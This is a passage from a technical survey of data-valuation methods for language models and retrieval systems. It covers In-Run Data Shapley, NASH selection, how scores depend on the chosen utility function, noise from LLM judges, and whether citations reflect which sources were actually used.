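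The evidence that RISE finds the right examples is mostly indirect. Ran and colleagues planted 438 examples with a trigger word in the set of 5,000, and RISE ranked them near the top for outputs that contained the word. When they added a million ordinary web documents, only 5.9% of the top ten results contained the trigger, though that was still about twice the 3.0% for keyword search.

They also used RISE to choose 5,000 training documents from a pool of 50,000 that was 90% junk. Of the documents it selected, 87.6% were good, compared with 63.8% for keyword search. A smaller model trained on the selection became much better at predicting good text, but its score on a set of science questions fell slightly, from 26.9% to 26.6%. Training on randomly chosen documents instead gave 28.3%. None of these tests compares RISE's scores with the effect of removing documents and retraining.

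### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which computes scores while the model trains. The method uses the fact that training consists of many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of documents, adds up their gradients and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction.

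The method treats each step as a separate game. The players are the documents in the batch, and the utility of a coalition is how much the loss on a validation text would fall if only those documents contributed to the step. Because the step is small, this fall is close to a sum of one term per document. The Shapley value of a document is then just its own term, with no coalitions to evaluate. The additivity axiom allows the program to sum these values over the whole run:

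$$\phi_z \approx \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z_{val}) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z).$$

The sum covers the steps whose batch contains document $z$, where $w_t$ denotes the parameters at step $t$, $\eta_t$ the step size and $z_{val}$ the validation text. A document scores well if its gradient points in the same direction as the validation text's gradient. A website's score is the sum of its documents' scores, unlike with nearest-neighbor Shapley.

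This first-order version ignores interactions between documents. A second-order version subtracts a term that measures how much a document's gradient overlaps with the rest of the batch. Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.1, the validation gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the curvature matrix is the identity. The batch contains two copies of one document and a third document that pushes the other way:

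| Document | Gradient | First-order value | Second-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | $(3, 0)$ | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Second copy | $(3, 0)$ | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Third document | $(-1, 1)$ | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| Sum | $(5, 1)$ | 1.1 | 0.97 |

The second-order values sum to 0.97, the exact fall in the loss. If the batch had only one copy, that copy would be worth 0.57. Adding a second almost doubles the copies' combined value, whereas A and B in the three-source example split the value of one fact. Copies reduce each other's value more over a whole run, because a fact the model has already learned produces smaller gradients. Two identical documents can then get different scores if one appears earlier in training.

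Computing a separate gradient for every document would make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding the validation text to the batch. Within a layer, a document's gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the errors passed back from its outputs. The program can therefore compare two documents' gradients by multiplying the similarity of their inputs by the similarity of their errors, much as RISE does for the output layer. Ordinary training already computes these inputs and errors.

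The overhead figures come from training the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on one A100 GPU. Training with first-order scores took almost the same time as ordinary training, and training with second-order scores took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each gradient separately. The approximation error for a single step was below 10% for first-order scores and below 4% for second-order scores.

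To test the scores, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens, removed the documents with negative second-order scores (about 16%) and trained again. The second run reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This shows that removing the low-scored documents as a group helped, but it doesn't test any one document's score. The saving also comes only after a full first run.

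The method requires the validation texts before training begins, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also points out. A developer who wants to score sources on questions users ask later would have to save copies of the model during training and use them to approximate the scores.

### A version for the Adam optimizer

The formula above assumes that the parameters move exactly along the gradients, as in plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step based on earlier gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated Shapley values by retraining under both algorithms and found a correlation of 0.06 between the two sets of values. They conclude that a document's value depends on the algorithm. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since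 Wang and Jia found almost no correlation even between runs that used the same algorithm.

The adapted method adds little overhead. With a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters, training ran at 95.1% of its normal speed and used almost the same memory. Within one Adam run, the adapted scores had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for the original formula. The effects of single steps are much easier to estimate than those of full retraining, where a change in an early step can affect every later one.

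Ding and colleagues also removed low-scored examples and retrained, using 5,000 sentences labeled as positive or negative. Accuracy was 88.8% when they removed 10% this way, compared with 87.0% when they removed a random 10%. When they removed 20%, the difference shrank to 0.4 points. The test set has 872 sentences, so these differences amount to about 15 and 3 sentences.

### First-Order In-Context Shapley

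Song and colleagues replace training with examples in the prompt. For each record in a fine-tuning dataset, their method finds the 15 records with the most similar prompts. It measures the log-probability the model assigns to the record's response, first with no example in the prompt and then with each of these neighbors as the example. The change in log-probability is the neighbor's marginal contribution to the empty coalition, which is why they call the method first-order. Each record needs 16 forward passes and no parameter updates.

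The cost was measured on the 160,800 preference pairs. The retraining figure below is a lower bound, and the figure for a single run is calculated from it. TracIn is an earlier method that adds up gradient dot products at a few checkpoints saved during training.

| Method | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from 100 retraining runs | at least 2,600, projected |
| TracIn with LoRA and three saved points | 100.5, projected |
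| One fine-tuning run | about 26, projected |
| First-Order In-Context Shapley | 9.7, measured |

Scoring every record takes a little over a third as much computation as one fine-tuning run. The full auditing procedure also sends 8,500 suspicious records to a second language model for review.

The scores approximate Shapley values for examples in a prompt. On 200 records from another dataset, their average rank correlation with those values was 0.66, compared with 0.73 between two independent halves of the reference estimate. Song and colleagues did not compare the scores with Shapley values from retraining. A record that helps as an example in a prompt may not help in the same way as training data.

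When the researchers retrained the model after deleting the records flagged by the scores, the share of test pairs on which it agreed with the human preference rose from 68.45% to 68.79%. The share rose to 68.96% when the second model reviewed the flagged records and the researchers corrected the wrong labels. Each figure comes from one full training run, so part of the gain may be chance.

The score used for this cleaning measures how much a record's neighbors change the probability of that record's response, not how much the record contributes. Another score, which measures how much a record helps its neighbors, is closer to a Shapley value. It was no better than random selection at finding wrong preference labels, but it did better on a dataset of graded answers, where the reviewing model confirmed 18 of 70 flagged pairs as errors, compared with 4 of 70 random pairs.

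A simpler signal from ordinary training did slightly better on the preference pairs. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 600 steps, about half a run, and ranked the records by their remaining loss. This ranking scored 0.706 at finding contradictory labels, compared with 0.657 for the in-context score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It took 8.4 to 12.4 GPU-hours, about the same as the in-context method. A developer who plans to fine-tune anyway can get this signal with almost no extra computation, but only after training has begun.

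## Whether a high score marks a good source

A source can be good because what it states is true, because it helps with the questions people ask, or because nothing else could take its place. In the three-source example, A and B are each more useful than C, but C is harder to replace. The closest score for each meaning, computed with a correctness utility, is as follows:

| Meaning of "good" | Closest score | A and B, each | C |
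|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | – | – |
| Useful for the questions asked | contribution to the empty coalition | 6 | 2 |
| Hard to replace | leave-one-out error | 0 | 2 |
| A mixture of useful and hard to replace | Shapley value | 3 | 2 |

No score measures truth directly. Response likelihood favored the false page about *Old Rambling House*, and a correctness utility can give a high score to a fabricated page that gives the right answer. A middling Shapley value could belong to one of several sources that state an important fact or to the only source of a minor one.

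### Accurate sources with low scores

An accurate page adds little if the model can already supply its content from memory. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from memory and 0.95 with the page in the prompt. The page then adds $\ln(0.95/0.9)$, or about 0.05, to the log-probability. If the probability from memory were 0.01 and the page still raised it to 0.95, the page would add about 4.6. The score of an unchanged encyclopedia may therefore fall when the operator switches to a model that was trained on more of its content.

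Larger models may also rely more on memory than smaller ones do when documents are available. In a test described in *Cited but Unused*, researchers replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Among cases with a clear result, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, still gave the original value 1.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

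Repetition also lowers scores, because copies of a fact share its Shapley value. Yet a reader might trust the fact more when ten sources agree. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, questions the usual premise that repeated content wastes space in the prompt, because a language model, rather than a person, reads the documents. If a second copy makes the model more likely to use a fact, that copy will get a positive score even under leave-one-out.

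### Documents that depend on each other

Nematov and colleagues built 20 questions for each of three relationships between documents: near-duplicates, documents that each supply part of the answer, and documents that the model has to combine in a chain. Each question came with ten documents, with the two relevant ones at the start of the prompt. The researchers ran every question twice, reversing the order of those two the second time.

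In the greeting example, as was typical of the near-duplicates, the document that came first got more credit. A publisher's score could therefore depend on which of two equivalent pages the retriever listed first. Averaging the scores over both orders would reduce this effect but double the number of evaluations.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, the paper that introduced RAG-E, reports no preference for early documents when they were in random order and averaged 50 to 90 words. The two findings may be compatible. Most retrieved documents differ in content, which can determine which one the model uses. Position can have more influence among near-duplicates because their content is almost the same.

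In the chained cases, the document with the final answer got most of the credit, regardless of which document came first. One question asked for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document named Lyra Vael as the most popular actor, and the other said Vael's salary was about 50 million credits. The salary document scored much higher, and the same pattern held on average for all three models in the study.

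This is surprising at first, because two documents that are useless apart should have equal Shapley values. For a game with only these two documents, call them A and B,

$$\phi_B - \phi_A = U(\{B\}) - U(\{A\}).$$

The unequal scores suggest that the salary document made the answer more probable on its own. This is plausible because the document contains both the name and the figure in the answer, so the model could assign those words a high probability without the information that Vael is the most popular actor.

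When each document supplied part of the answer, both correctly received high scores. But in the published example, the question asked for the two functions of a magical loom, and the model replied only that the loom "performs two functions". Both documents received high scores even though the answer named neither function.

### What interaction scores add

Nematov and colleagues point out that duplicates and complements can look the same, with one document scoring high and the other slightly lower. The scores hide the difference, but the utilities of the coalitions reveal it. In each row below, two documents are together worth 6 points:

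| Relationship | Each alone | Both | Shapley value, each | Leave-one-out, each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| Separate parts of the answer | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Chain | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The last column is the value of the pair minus the values of its members. When other sources are present, the same comparison for a coalition $S$ of those sources is

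$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = U(S \cup \{i,j\}) - U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S \cup \{j\}) + U(S).$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over coalitions of the other sources. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies it to pairs of words and image patches. The index is positive when a pair is worth more together than separately, and negative when its members repeat or conflict with each other. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members. Each duplicate gets $6-3$ and each link in the chain gets $0+3$, so they all receive the same value, 3.

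Leave-one-out differs between the three rows, but a useless document could also score zero. Comparing the leave-one-out score with the document's contribution alone resolves this. A document that contributes a lot alone but little when added last has content that the others repeat, and one with the opposite pattern needs the others. For ten documents, this comparison takes 22 evaluations, including the empty prompt, but it doesn't identify which other documents a document overlaps with or needs. An interaction score for each of the 45 pairs does, and it requires no further model runs if the utilities of all the coalitions are already stored.

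*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a summary that takes less computation, the redundancy-synergy index. It subtracts the total information the sources provide individually from the information they provide together. The same arithmetic on the three-source example gives $8 - (6+6+2) = -6$, which correctly indicates repetition. But a prompt with one duplicate pair and one chained pair could have an index of zero, because the two effects cancel out.

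### Whether the top scorers make a good set

An operator who can keep only two of the three sources might choose A and B, which have the highest Shapley values. Together they earn 6 points, while either of the other pairs earns 8 and a randomly chosen pair earns 7.3 on average.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the scores alone may not reveal this. In its example, three sources each have a Shapley value of $1/3$ in two different situations. In the first, each source covers a different third of the validation questions. In the second, sources 1 and 2 both cover the same two thirds, and source 3 covers the rest.

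| Sources kept | Accuracy if each covers a different third | Accuracy if 1 and 2 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Someone who knows only the Shapley values can't tell which situation applies, or that keeping source 3 matters in one of them.

Their theorem generalizes the example. For any list of Shapley values and any two sets of sources, one utility function with those Shapley values makes the first set at least as good as the second, and another makes the second set better. In the worst case, a rule that compares the sets using only the scores therefore does no better than random guessing. This happens because the Shapley value discards information. With ten sources, it reduces the utilities of 1,023 nonempty coalitions to ten numbers. The result also holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

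The theorem allows any utility function, so it doesn't mean that Shapley values usually perform this badly. An operator who has evaluated every coalition can read the best set directly from the results, so the theorem matters only for estimates and shortcut formulas that produce scores without all those evaluations.

Shapley values do select the best set under some conditions. One is that the sources divide into good and bad, and replacing a bad source with a good one never lowers the utility. This helps explain the successes in finding wrong labels. Another is that the utility has the form

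$$U(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big),$$

where each source has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ is an increasing function. The three-source example can't have this form. A alone beats C alone, so A would need the larger weight, but B and C together beat A and B together, so C would need the larger weight.

In experiments with logistic regression, Wang and colleagues compared training sets chosen by Shapley value with 50,000 random sets of each size. On clean data, the chosen sets were about as good as the average random set and well below the best one. When many labels were wrong, the chosen sets came close to the best random set or beat it. The researchers also fitted a function of the form above to the utilities already sampled. Selection by Shapley value usually worked well when the fit was close, but the outcome was hard to predict when the fit was poor. An operator could run this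 check without any extra evaluations.

### NASH: separate scores for each question

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, reply that the scores can still be useful if one doesn't average them over all the questions first. They call a utility function Shapley-informative if the total score of a set is enough to predict its utility. Formally, for a random set $M$ of a given size and some fixed function $f$,

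$$\Pr\Big[\big|U(M) - f\big(\textstyle\sum_{i \in M}\phi_i\big)\big| \le \epsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The prediction is within $\epsilon$ of the true utility, except with probability $\delta$.

Accuracy over a whole validation set often fails this condition because different sources help with different questions. Correctness on a single question is much simpler. Tian and colleagues assume that, for a given question, each source may turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, but never both. They prove that one can then predict whether the answer is right by checking whether the total score passes a threshold. In their example of choosing 400 items from 2,000, the chance of a wrong prediction is at most 0.36%.

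The exact thresholds are unknown, so their method, NASH, maximizes a smooth substitute. If $\phi_i(v)$ is the Shapley value of item $i$ for question $v$, NASH looks for the set $M$ with the highest

$$\sum_v \Big(1 - e^{-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(v)}\Big).$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how quickly a question stops mattering once the selected items cover it. NASH starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that raises the total most.

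This resolves the example with overlapping sources. Treat each third of the validation set as one question. Sources 1 and 2 each have a value of $1/2$ on two of the questions, and source 3 has a value of 1 on the remaining one. With $\lambda = 1$, the gains are:

| Step | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | NASH adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 1 (tied with 2) |
| Second | – | 0.48 | 0.63 | 3 |

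NASH therefore chooses one of the best pairs, although all three sources have the same overall Shapley value. The theorem still holds, because NASH uses a separate score for each source on each question instead of one score per source. These scores require no extra model runs, since accuracy is already an average over questions.

In the main experiments, NASH chose better training sets than random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every size. The experiments included fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and BERT, an early language model. Once the Shapley values were available, NASH took about 53 seconds to choose 10,000 of 20,000 training examples, using 5,000 validation examples. NASH still chose better sets when the researchers added wrong labels, although Data Shapley improved.

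All these tests selected training data. The same calculation could select websites for a search corpus, but a page that helps beside one document and misleads beside another would break the consistency assumption. Tian and colleagues also describe an earlier guarantee for utilities with diminishing returns. The set of sources with the highest Shapley values is worth at least $r^2$ times the best set of that size, where $r$ is the lowest ratio of any source's leave-one-out score to its contribution alone. With $r = 0.8$ the guarantee is 64%, but it falls to zero if the other sources fully repeat the content of even one source.

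### Retrieval rank and measured contribution

The system already computes the retriever's ranking, but it is a poor substitute for measured contribution. The RAG-E experiments compared this ranking with estimated Shapley values for two retrievers, three language models and three collections of questions, with ten documents per question. The retriever's top document differed from the one with the highest estimated Shapley value in 47% to 90% of questions, depending on the combination. Two unrelated rankings of ten documents would have different top documents 90% of the time. In 16% to 77.5% of questions, the retriever's top document was not among the three with the highest estimated Shapley values.

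A document's score depends on the language model as well as on the document's content. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts from Wikidata, one retriever's top document did not come first in 87% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 52% with Gemma 3 12B.

Agreement between the rankings was associated with better answers. Among answers that contained the reference answer, high agreement was more than twice as common as low agreement on PopQA, and more than four times as common on QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers. Easier questions could produce both higher agreement and better answers, so this doesn't prove that agreement improves answers.

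### Citations and measured contribution

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources as it writes. If those citations matched the sources' contributions, there would be little need to compute scores. Direct comparisons are rare. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) reports one worked example, in which a model correctly answered that the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model cited the two right documents, but leave-one-out tests classed one of them as having little influence and seven uncited documents as influential.

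The example is weak evidence because the test measured how much the wording of a newly generated answer changed after each deletion, so a harmless rephrasing counted as influence. The threshold was also set at the median, subject to a minimum value, so about half of the documents would normally count as influential whatever their effect.

Other experiments test whether a citation shows where an answer came from. In the altered-passage test from *Cited but Unused*, Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory most often, in 15.7% of cases. For the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, although the passages no longer contained the value in the answer. The share of answers from memory depends on the size of the alteration. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century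 off.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, left the evidence in place and tried to move the citation. They copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Citations moved this way for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims on four datasets. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they were built from.

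*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B's internals, suggests why this happens. Whether the model cites a document depends largely on a process that matches names in the question with names in the document, and this process can run alongside the one that produces the answer. Strengthening the components involved by 20% made more than 90% of the missing citations appear and had almost no effect on the answers.

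Two documents that support the same fact may not be cited equally often. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, studied 113 such pairs with GPT-5.4 as the search agent. Rewriting one document with headings and lists instead of continuous prose gave it 0.50 more citations per answer, although this also changed some of the wording. Top-ranked documents were 42.3 percentage points more likely to be cited than fifth-ranked ones. But swapping the order of two matched documents changed the citation rate by only 7.9 points in the main test and not at all in a follow-up, so most of the gap probably reflects other differences between the documents. When the model answered again from identical input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a document changed.

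In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), the model was about 26 percentage points more likely to cite documents it had written itself, after controlling for eight measures of quality. AI authorship in general made no difference. A publisher paid by citation count could therefore lose income to a copy of its own article that the model had rewritten, even if the copy added no information.

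## How the scores depend on the chosen utility function

In the three-source example, the author's name earns 6 points and the date earns 2. Suppose the operator decides that half an answer is worthless, so a coalition earns 8 points if it has both facts and nothing otherwise. The sources and the full answer stay the same, but the scores change:

| Score | A and B, each (points per fact) | C (points per fact) | A and B, each (all or nothing) | C (all or nothing) |
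|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Shapley | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Banzhaf | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

C now completes the answer in four of the six arrival orders, so it moves from last place to first by both Shapley and Banzhaf values. Both ways of marking the answer are reasonable, and the Shapley values satisfy the axioms under either one.

### Three kinds of arbitrary choice

Diehl and Wilson studied this problem for training data. They describe three choices that a developer has to make when defining a utility function, with little guidance from the original task.

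One choice is how to treat very small coalitions. Suppose an analyst fits an ordinary regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The regression has no unique solution for a coalition of 80 records, so the analyst could switch to a related method that has one, or treat the coalition as worthless. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default. In the three-source example, giving no points to coalitions of one source changes the Shapley values to 2.3, 2.3 and 3.3, which puts C first.

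We must also choose the scale of the performance measure. Mean squared error and its square root always give the same best model, as do any two measures related by a strictly increasing function. But changing the scale changes the size of each marginal contribution. If we cube the utilities in the example and divide by 64, 0 and 8 stay the same, 6 becomes 3.4 and 2 becomes 0.1. The coalitions stay in the same order, but the Shapley values become 2.4, 2.4 and 3.1.

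The last choice is the relative cost of different errors. For a classifier, Diehl and Wilson use a measure called net benefit,

$$T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F,$$

where $T$ is the true-positive rate, $F$ is the false-positive rate and $p$ sets the cost of a false positive. Suppose a record raises $T$ by 5 percentage points and $F$ by 4. Its marginal contribution is 1 point at $p=0.5$ and −1 point at $p=0.6$.

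### How far the scores can move

To measure the effect of these choices, Diehl and Wilson compare the best and worst outcomes for a group of records over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of defensible utility functions:

$$\text{range} = \max_{U,\,U' \in \mathcal{U}} \big[F(U) - F(U')\big].$$

Here $F$ is how well the group does, measured by its share of the payout, a record's rank, or the fraction of the group left after the operator deletes the lowest-scored records. Payouts are in units of the average payout, so a range of 4 means that the choice of utility can change a record's payout by four times the average.

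The experiments covered three classification and two regression datasets, with one choice changed at a time. The cut-off for small coalitions went up to 10% of the dataset, the regression error was either squared or not, and $p$ ranged from 0.5 to 0.6. In a credit dataset, changing the small-coalition cut-off could shift the median record's Shapley payout by about 5 times the average payout, and some records' payouts by up to 15 times the average. The total payout to a randomly chosen group of records could also rise or fall.

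The effect on filtering was smaller. When the operator deleted the bottom 10% of records, 2% to 5% of all records were deleted under one utility but kept under another, which is still a lot for a filter that removes so few.

Leave-one-out does not depend on how small coalitions are treated because it never uses them. Every score subtracts $U(N \setminus \{i\})$ from the same $U(N)$, so the ranking depends only on the order of the utilities after each deletion. A change of scale that preserves this order does not affect the ranking, but a change in the penalty for errors can. Banzhaf rankings were much steadier than Shapley rankings when the small-coalition rule changed, but about as unstable when the scale or the error penalty changed.

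### Searching for a favorable utility

A biased valuer could try several defensible utility functions and publish the one that gives a favored group its highest scores. Diehl and Wilson show that this search can take little computation even when there are too many options to try one by one.

For small coalitions, the group's total score is a weighted sum of utilities that splits into a separate sum for each coalition size. The valuer can therefore choose the best rule for each size independently. With ten sizes and three rules for each, there are 59,049 combinations, but the valuer needs to compare only 30 sums.

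The penalty for errors is even easier to manipulate. The group's total changes linearly with $p/(1-p)$, so the most favorable value is always at one end of the permitted range.

An honest valuer can run the same search to see how much the score depends on these choices, and publish the range beside it. This would not stop a dishonest valuer, so Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties agree on a utility function, or that regulators limit which ones are acceptable.

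### Measuring the stability of a ranking

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, measure how much a utility function can change before the ranking of sources does. They consider mixtures of two base utilities. Semivalues are linear in the utility, so a source's score under a mixture is the same mixture of its scores under the two base utilities.

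If an operator gives weight $\nu$ to the points-per-fact utility and $1-\nu$ to the all-or-nothing utility, the Shapley value of A is $3\nu + 1.33(1-\nu)$ and that of C is $2\nu + 5.33(1-\nu)$. The two are equal at $\nu = 0.8$, so A and B rank above C only if the points-per-fact utility gets more than 80% of the weight.

To compare many records, Tamine and colleagues plot each one as a point whose coordinates are its two base scores. Each mixture corresponds to a direction in this plane, and the records rank by how far they lie along it. As the direction turns, pairs of records swap ranks. The robustness measure $R_p$ is the average angle one can turn before $p$ pairs have swapped, divided by 45 degrees, the largest possible average. It equals 1 when all the points lie on a straight line, and is close to 0 when a tiny turn is enough to swap $p$ pairs. Computing it takes no further training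 once the scores are available.

The table shows results for four of the eight classification datasets, each cut to 100 training records. The middle columns give Kendall's tau between rankings based on accuracy and on F1, a common measure that balances missed positives against false alarms. The last two columns give $R_{500}$, which allows about a tenth of the 4,950 pairs of records to swap order.

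| Dataset | Tau, Shapley | Tau, Banzhaf | $R_{500}$, Shapley | $R_{500}$, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

On the credit data, switching from accuracy to F1 reversed more pairs of records in the Shapley ranking than it left in the same order. On average, fewer than two of the top ten records stayed in the top ten, compared with more than nine under Banzhaf. The accuracy and F1 rankings used the same random arrival orders and training settings, so the change of measure caused the difference.

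Banzhaf had the highest $R_{500}$ on all eight datasets, and Beta(4,1) did about as badly as Shapley. Tamine and colleagues attribute this to coalition size. On the Titanic data, the two base utilities agree most closely about which records help when coalitions are medium-sized, and Banzhaf puts most of its weight on those coalitions. On the breast cancer data, they agree at every size, so the choice of semivalue matters less.

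Banzhaf's advantage doesn't extend to log-loss, which scores the probability a model assigns to the correct label instead of counting correct labels. Banzhaf's tau between accuracy and negative log-loss ranged from −0.53 to 0.38 across the eight datasets. Shapley's ranged from −0.59 to 0.67 and was higher than Banzhaf's on five of them.

### What carries over to retrieved documents

Both papers valued single records used to train small models, so their numbers may not apply to documents in a prompt, though the choices behind those numbers mostly do.

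Changing the scale has the same effect on any utility. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.001 without documents, 0.1 with document X, 0.8 with document Y and 0.9 with both. X gets 35% of the total Shapley value if the utility is the log-probability, but only 11% if it is the probability itself. The log-loss result may matter most in practice, because an operator can also choose between marking answers as right or wrong and measuring the probability of the right answer.

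Small coalitions are less of a problem because a language model can answer from one document or none. But an operator may want the system to refuse when it has too little evidence. With ten sources, treating a single document like an empty prompt would affect 20% of the weight in a Shapley value and 2% in a Banzhaf value. Choosing whether to divide the additive top-K utility by $K$ or by the number of documents used also affects how small coalitions are scored.

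The scores depend on how heavily the utility function penalizes a wrong answer relative to a refusal. If a refusal scores 0 and a right answer scores 1, a source that turns five refusals into right answers and four into wrong ones raises utility by 1 when a wrong answer scores −1, but lowers it by 1 when a wrong answer scores −1.5. An operator who has stored the answers for every coalition of sources can search for a favorable penalty without running the model again.

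*RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from retrieval. Its system fills in missing code using ten snippets from elsewhere in the same project. Huo, Zeng and colleagues compared three utilities for valuing the snippets: the log-probability of the correct code, whether the model's output matched that code exactly, and how similar the two were. They then trained a separate model on the labels from each utility to decide which snippets to keep.

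The log-probability utility gave the best completions. Models trained with the exact-match and similarity utilities produced 58.1% and 59.0% exact matches, respectively. Huo and colleagues explain that a snippet may give the model the right variable type without making the whole line correct, in which case an exact-match utility gives the snippet no credit. A small change in the prompt can also change the output completely. Their test shows which utility trains a better filter, but it doesn't measure how much the snippets' rankings differ between utilities.

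### Noise in the utility

Even after the operator has chosen a utility function, measuring it can introduce errors. The two equivalent answers that Patel and colleagues' judge graded 0.3 and 1.0 both said that Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and named the same two books. The judge gave each answer the same grade in all ten runs. The system had written one of them with an extra, irrelevant source in the prompt. By the grades in the paper's table, that source's marginal contribution is 0.7, when it should be about zero. (The caption lists the grades in the opposite order, which would make it −0.7.)

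If $e(S)$ is the error in the utility of coalition $S$, every marginal contribution includes the difference between two errors, $e(S \cup \{i\}) - e(S)$. When the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$. Averaging over many coalitions cancels much of this. For a semivalue with weights $w_k$, computed from one measurement of each coalition, the standard deviation of the score is

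$$\sigma\sqrt{2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}w_k^2}.$$

Suppose there are ten sources and each utility measurement has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in a source's score then has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$ for leave-one-out, $0.22\sigma$ for Shapley and $0.06\sigma$ for Banzhaf. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Shapley values have errors of about 0.04, while the values themselves average at most 0.1 because ten sources share at most 1 point. Banzhaf weights reduce the error to about 0.01, but the scores no longer sum to the total.

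Leave-one-out does badly here partly because it uses only 11 measurements. Repeating each one 93 times would take as many evaluations as exact Shapley and reduce its error to $0.15\sigma$, but only if each repetition produced a new error. Patel and colleagues' judge gave identical text the same grade, so grading it again would not have helped. The system would have to write the answer again, or the operator would have to vary the judge's instructions.

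The wording of those instructions can change the judge's verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items, each with two differently worded versions of the same instruction. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often each judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt. In a smaller test on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict on several of them. The wording of the judge's prompt is therefore another arbitrary choice that a biased valuer could exploit.

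Independent errors are also easier to average out than errors in the same direction. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) shows that the variance of a Shapley value depends on the covariances between a source's marginal contributions as well as on their variances. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that a judge's consistency can depend on the language and style of a response. If a source makes the model write in a style that the judge marks down, the errors all lower the score, and averaging over coalitions doesn't remove them.

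If answers are random and the program generates a new one each time it needs a coalition's utility, the Shapley values may not sum to the total, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP*. In the three-source example, the utility of {A} counts toward A's score and against the scores of B and C. If the program measures it as 6 for A but as 5 for B and C, the scores sum to 8.33 instead of 8. Storing one result per coalition and reusing it fixes the sum, but any error in the stored result remains.

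MaxShapley avoids much of this noise because it doesn't grade a new answer for every coalition. Its support ratings can still be wrong, but the effect of an error is more limited. In the earlier example with ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, lowering X's rating to 0.7 reduces X's score from 0.57 to 0.37 and leaves Y's and Z's scores unchanged.

For the other methods, Patel and colleagues set scores below 0.05 to zero and rescaled the rest, because tiny scores for irrelevant sources were disturbing the rankings. In one test on MuSiQUE, this raised the rank correlation between MaxShapley and exact Shapley by 0.113. However, such a cut-off could leave a source that makes a small but real contribution unpaid.

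An operator can also report an interval with each score. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which values the sections of companies' risk disclosures, repeats the calculation 30 times and gives the mean with a 95% confidence interval. Averaging is justified because Shapley values are linear, so their mean equals the Shapley value of the mean utility. If a source's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, 30 runs give an interval of about ±0.04. The operator should change the wording of the judge prompt between runs so that the interval includes the variation due to wording.

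## Paying publishers by estimated contribution

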